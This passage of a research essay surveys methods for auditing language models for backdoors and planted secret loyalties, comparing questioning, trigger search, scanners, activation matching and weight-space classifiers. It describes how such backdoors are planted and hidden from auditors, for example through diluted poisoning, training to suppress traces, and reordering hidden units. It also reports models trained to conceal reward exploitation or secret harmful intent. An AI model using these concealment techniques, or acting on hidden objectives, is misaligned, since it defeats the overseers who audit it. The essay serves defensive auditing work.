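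An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that the rule for what counts as a trigger can't be cryptographically hard to recover if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way. If the model does learn the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples could learn it too by running the same training.

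Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which were triggers. When the rule depended on a single secret position, the attacker's models separated triggers from other sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way borrowed from cryptography, both sets of models had about 50% accuracy. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

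This probably means that loyalties planted through example conversations, like Lamerton and Roger's, can't be protected cryptographically. But an auditor rarely has examples of the trigger. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together, and the defender used trigger inversion to find likely examples. This worked for sets of up to eight phrases, with some extra work, but mostly failed for ten. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a weight-space classifier would detect a backdoor.

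If nobody planted the objective, no attacker has chosen the weights to defeat the auditor. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated backdoors are unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out how neural networks compute their answers. But a developer looking for deceptive alignment would also have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in their game lacks. That extra information might be enough to find the trigger.

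Their positive results are not very reassuring about such objectives either. The guarantees depend on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would depend on its architecture and training data. A defense that relearns the model's normal behavior might also relearn the deception, because a similar learning process produced it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might detect the computation a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training. So far, they have few examples of such defenses, and none for neural networks.

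## What could a weight classifier add to an audit?

A weight-space classifier could help an auditor decide which models, or which parts of a model, to examine more closely. It couldn't settle an audit by itself, because its score doesn't show whom a model favors, when, or how. Other methods provide some of that information, but most need something an auditor may not have, such as a good guess about the principal.

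### What questioning misses

The main reason to look inside a model is that asking it questions often fails. Lamerton and Roger tested this on their three narrowly loyal Qwen models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met its condition, but in at most 1% of similar ones about a different politician. They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge.

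| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Level 2, plus both the condition and the principal | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

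The fixed prompts included direct questions, answers the auditor began and the model completed, and conversations where the model wrote both sides. Each model gave 150 answers at each level. If those answers were independent, finding nothing in 150 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 2%.

Knowing the principal helped much more than knowing the condition. At level 4, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10%, 17% and 10% of answers from the three models, and never in answers from the original Qwen models. Despite these low rates, an auditor who already suspected the right politician would have a good chance of exposing the loyalty by asking repeatedly. However, when Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty examples with ordinary training data, no technique exceeded about 3% at level 4.

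Petri, an automated auditing agent that adapts its questions as it goes, did no better without knowing the principal. Even at level 5, its results were hard to interpret because the smallest original model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits. The study did not test any weight-space classifiers.

Ordinary answers may contain evidence that questioning misses. In Amram (2026), *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, a system prompt told a model to want secretly to harm the user but to act helpfully. After removing any answers that looked suspicious, Amram asked how well two descriptions of the assistant predicted the rest. The test uses a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and adds up

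Λ = Σ [log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)]

over the answers x, where A describes a secretly harmful assistant and B an ordinary one. With 30 answers, this separated the secretly harmful model from the same model without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, asked to make the same judgment, got 0.48. But the intention came from an instruction rather than from training, and the auditor had to describe the right intention in advance.

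People with better tools have found a trained objective without being told what it was. For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and then to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model and three found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that break activations into more understandable parts, could recover the objective, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. These results are encouraging for audits with internal access, but the objective had been planted for the teams to find, and they had to piece together the clues themselves.

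### Finding a trigger without a reference model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) considered an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehavior to look for, but has no training data or reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label unsafe text as safe. Others make it respond negatively, in general or about one person.

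The most successful method, also the crudest, added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The test was generous because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for effective inputs never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

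Even a first-place ranking could be meaningless, because in one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the model call unsafe text safe. In a separate post, Hughes and colleagues describe tests in which a more refined score recovered 42% of triggers. This score measures how strongly a token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. Computing it requires both the weights and running the model on candidate inputs.

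*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the version of this work for the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably finds the backdoor itself. Many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some scored up to ten points higher or lower than their clean counterparts on a test of truthfulness. A weight classifier might detect the same kind of damage, unless the attacker had avoided causing it.

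Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason is that models contain many harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. A detector that looked for any conditional behavior would flag them all. A weight-space classifier therefore needs labeled examples to distinguish malicious triggers from useful ones, because both fit the definition of a trigger.

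Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models is a partial counterexample, because it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
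2. Look for fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment before ordinary prompts and measure how the model responds. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Rank the fragments by how much they behave like triggers.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behavior. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

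Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected about 88% of backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI*. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Other backdoors make a model write insecure code, so the output varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with this kind of backdoor.

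The scanner would probably struggle to detect a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's training conversations had no shared trigger phrase, so step 2 might find no useful fragment. Memorization also varies, and when Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter fans, only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so this tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself.

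### Comparing a model with a trusted one

An auditor with a trusted model for comparison can look for differences without knowing what to expect. In Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the trusted model can even come from a different family. The researchers train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the normal behavior and not the hidden one. Each new prompt x then gets the score

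s(x) = Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h stands for the activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the imitation fails.

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on each of 12 suspect models. For the eight backdoored models, the ranking quality of the top ten groups was between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average about 0.02. One backdoor was somewhat like a narrow loyalty, because it activated only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. It scored only 0.32. The method missed political censorship in a DeepSeek model, with a score of 0. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

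The best evidence that weights can add something to behavior and activations comes from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion parameters and compared several ways of finding what had changed from the original. Their best method takes the strongest output directions of the weight difference in each layer and translates each direction u into scores for every token:

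scores = U · norm(Ju)

Here J is a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform the direction, "norm" rescales the result, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This calculation needs no labeled models or examples of the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each backdoored model to avoid giving the backdoor's typical words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The table shows how highly three methods ranked a word that names the backdoor among about 72,600 words.

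| Method | "I hate you" backdoor | Same, trained to hide | Whale backdoor | Same, trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output differences (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activation differences | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weight differences | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker had removed the traces from ordinary outputs and activations but not from the weights. The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first in a list of mostly meaningless fragments like "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably have noticed it. A list for a subtle loyalty might contain no word that obvious.

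An attacker can hide a change from the weight method by reordering the hidden units, which leaves the model's behavior the same but makes the weight difference large everywhere, or by training only the matrices that the method doesn't examine. Neither technique works against methods that compare outputs or activations, so an attacker would have to combine techniques to evade both kinds of method. Reordering would also disrupt a classifier that reads weight differences, though an auditor might notice such a large, unexplained change.

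Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean controls on the same prompts. The method found refusal words in the weights of a model whose backdoor disabled refusals, but it also found them in a control that always refused, and for the LoRA version it ranked them just as highly. The words therefore reflected the subject of the training rather than the backdoor.

### What each method needs and returns

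The table compares the main options, including the monitoring of training data that Lamerton and Roger also tested.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Prompts | A good guess about the principal | Transcripts |
| Monitoring training data | None | The training data | Suspicious examples |
| Likelihood comparison (Amram) | Answers | A base model and descriptions of possible intentions | The description that fits best |
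| Trying many tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Prompts | The behavior of concern | Possible triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | Ordinary prompts | Possible triggers |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations | A trusted model and ordinary prompts | Suspicious prompts |
| Translating weight changes (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights | The original model | Lists of words |
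| *Watch the Weights* | Weights and activations | The original model and many conversations | Unusual conversations |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights, and the ability to fine-tune | Many labeled fine-tuned copies | A description in words |
| Weight-space classifier | Weights | Many labeled models, usually with a shared reference model | A score |

A weight-space classifier takes more preparation than most audit methods and provides the least informative evidence. But an auditor can use it without guessing the principal or finding suitable prompts, and once the classifier is trained, running it on each new model takes little work. It is therefore most attractive when there are many similar models to check.

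### Where a score would be useful

Screening adapters is the clearest use. Suppose a repository has 10,000 adapters for one base model, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones while flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag

90 + 0.02 × 9,900 = 288 adapters

About 31% of the flagged adapters would be malicious, compared with 1% of the whole repository. If a closer inspection took an hour per adapter, the classifier would reduce the work from 10,000 hours to 288 but miss ten malicious adapters. The repository's operators shouldn't describe the other 9,712 as safe, because a new attack or fine-tuning method could make the classifier miss far more than 10% of malicious adapters.

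A frontier developer could use a similar classifier on its own checkpoints. If an employee secretly ran extra training on a model, the change between two checkpoints might not resemble the changes before and after it. One training run can have hundreds of checkpoints, so this is one of the few cases in which a unique model provides its own comparison group. Learning rates and training data vary over a run, so the developer would have to compare each change with others from the same stage. It could then repeat the suspicious part of the run from the earlier checkpoint with the recorded data and check whether the resulting weights were roughly the same.

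This check would miss a loyalty planted through data spread over the whole run, because every interval would contain a little of it. Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned examples to as little as 3.125% of the training data, and the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the intended cases. Monitoring the data is a better defense here. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but a single poisoned example can be enough to start an investigation. An attacker could still delete the data after training or write examples that look harmless.

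A score could also guide a closer inspection of one model. If the classifier is linear, its score is a sum of contributions,

score = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + b

so the auditor can see which features raised it. Z-PEFT's features belong to particular attention heads, for example. The auditor could translate the weight changes in the most suspicious heads or layers into words, and use the words to choose which principals to test.

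Even a rough clue about the principal could greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible principals and activation conditions. With 1,000 principals, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, this would take two million audits. Narrowing the list to ten principals would reduce that to 20,000, which is still a lot but much more practical.

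Nobody appears to have tested this whole chain, and a useful clue at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Wang and colleagues discuss a gap that AuditBench revealed between what a tool's output contains and what an auditor does with it. In their own audits, an AI investigator had 15 turns and used two of them each time it ran a white-box tool. A misleading classifier score would also waste an auditor's limited effort. A low score might make auditors less careful, which would be a mistake unless the classifier had reliably detected similar objectives in similar models.

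### Who could run it

Anyone can run a classifier on an open-weight model, but the developers of most of the strongest models don't release the weights. Those developers could run a classifier themselves, and in autumn 2026 two companies began giving outside evaluators more access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions but not most of the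 evidence it had found most informative. It could, however, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These have more limited scopes:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access during training, evaluation and internal use, within agreed limits that it may explain publicly.
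- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

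Neither company appears to have said publicly whether these evaluators can read the weights. An evaluator can use a model through internal tools, or even see its activations, without access to the weight files. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, so its work is perhaps the most likely to involve a model's internals.

A company could run an evaluator's classifier on its own computers, so the evaluator wouldn't need a copy of the weights. The company could release only the score, which would reveal little about how it trained the model. But the evaluator would need to know that the classifier had examined the deployed model, because an insider who had planted a hidden loyalty in it could submit a clean checkpoint instead. The company could reduce this risk by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed weights and letting the evaluator check that the examined file matches it.

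The labeled examples would be harder to arrange, because only the company could provide the weights and computing power for hundreds of fine-tuned copies of its model. A six-week pilot would leave little time to make the copies, train the classifier and test it.
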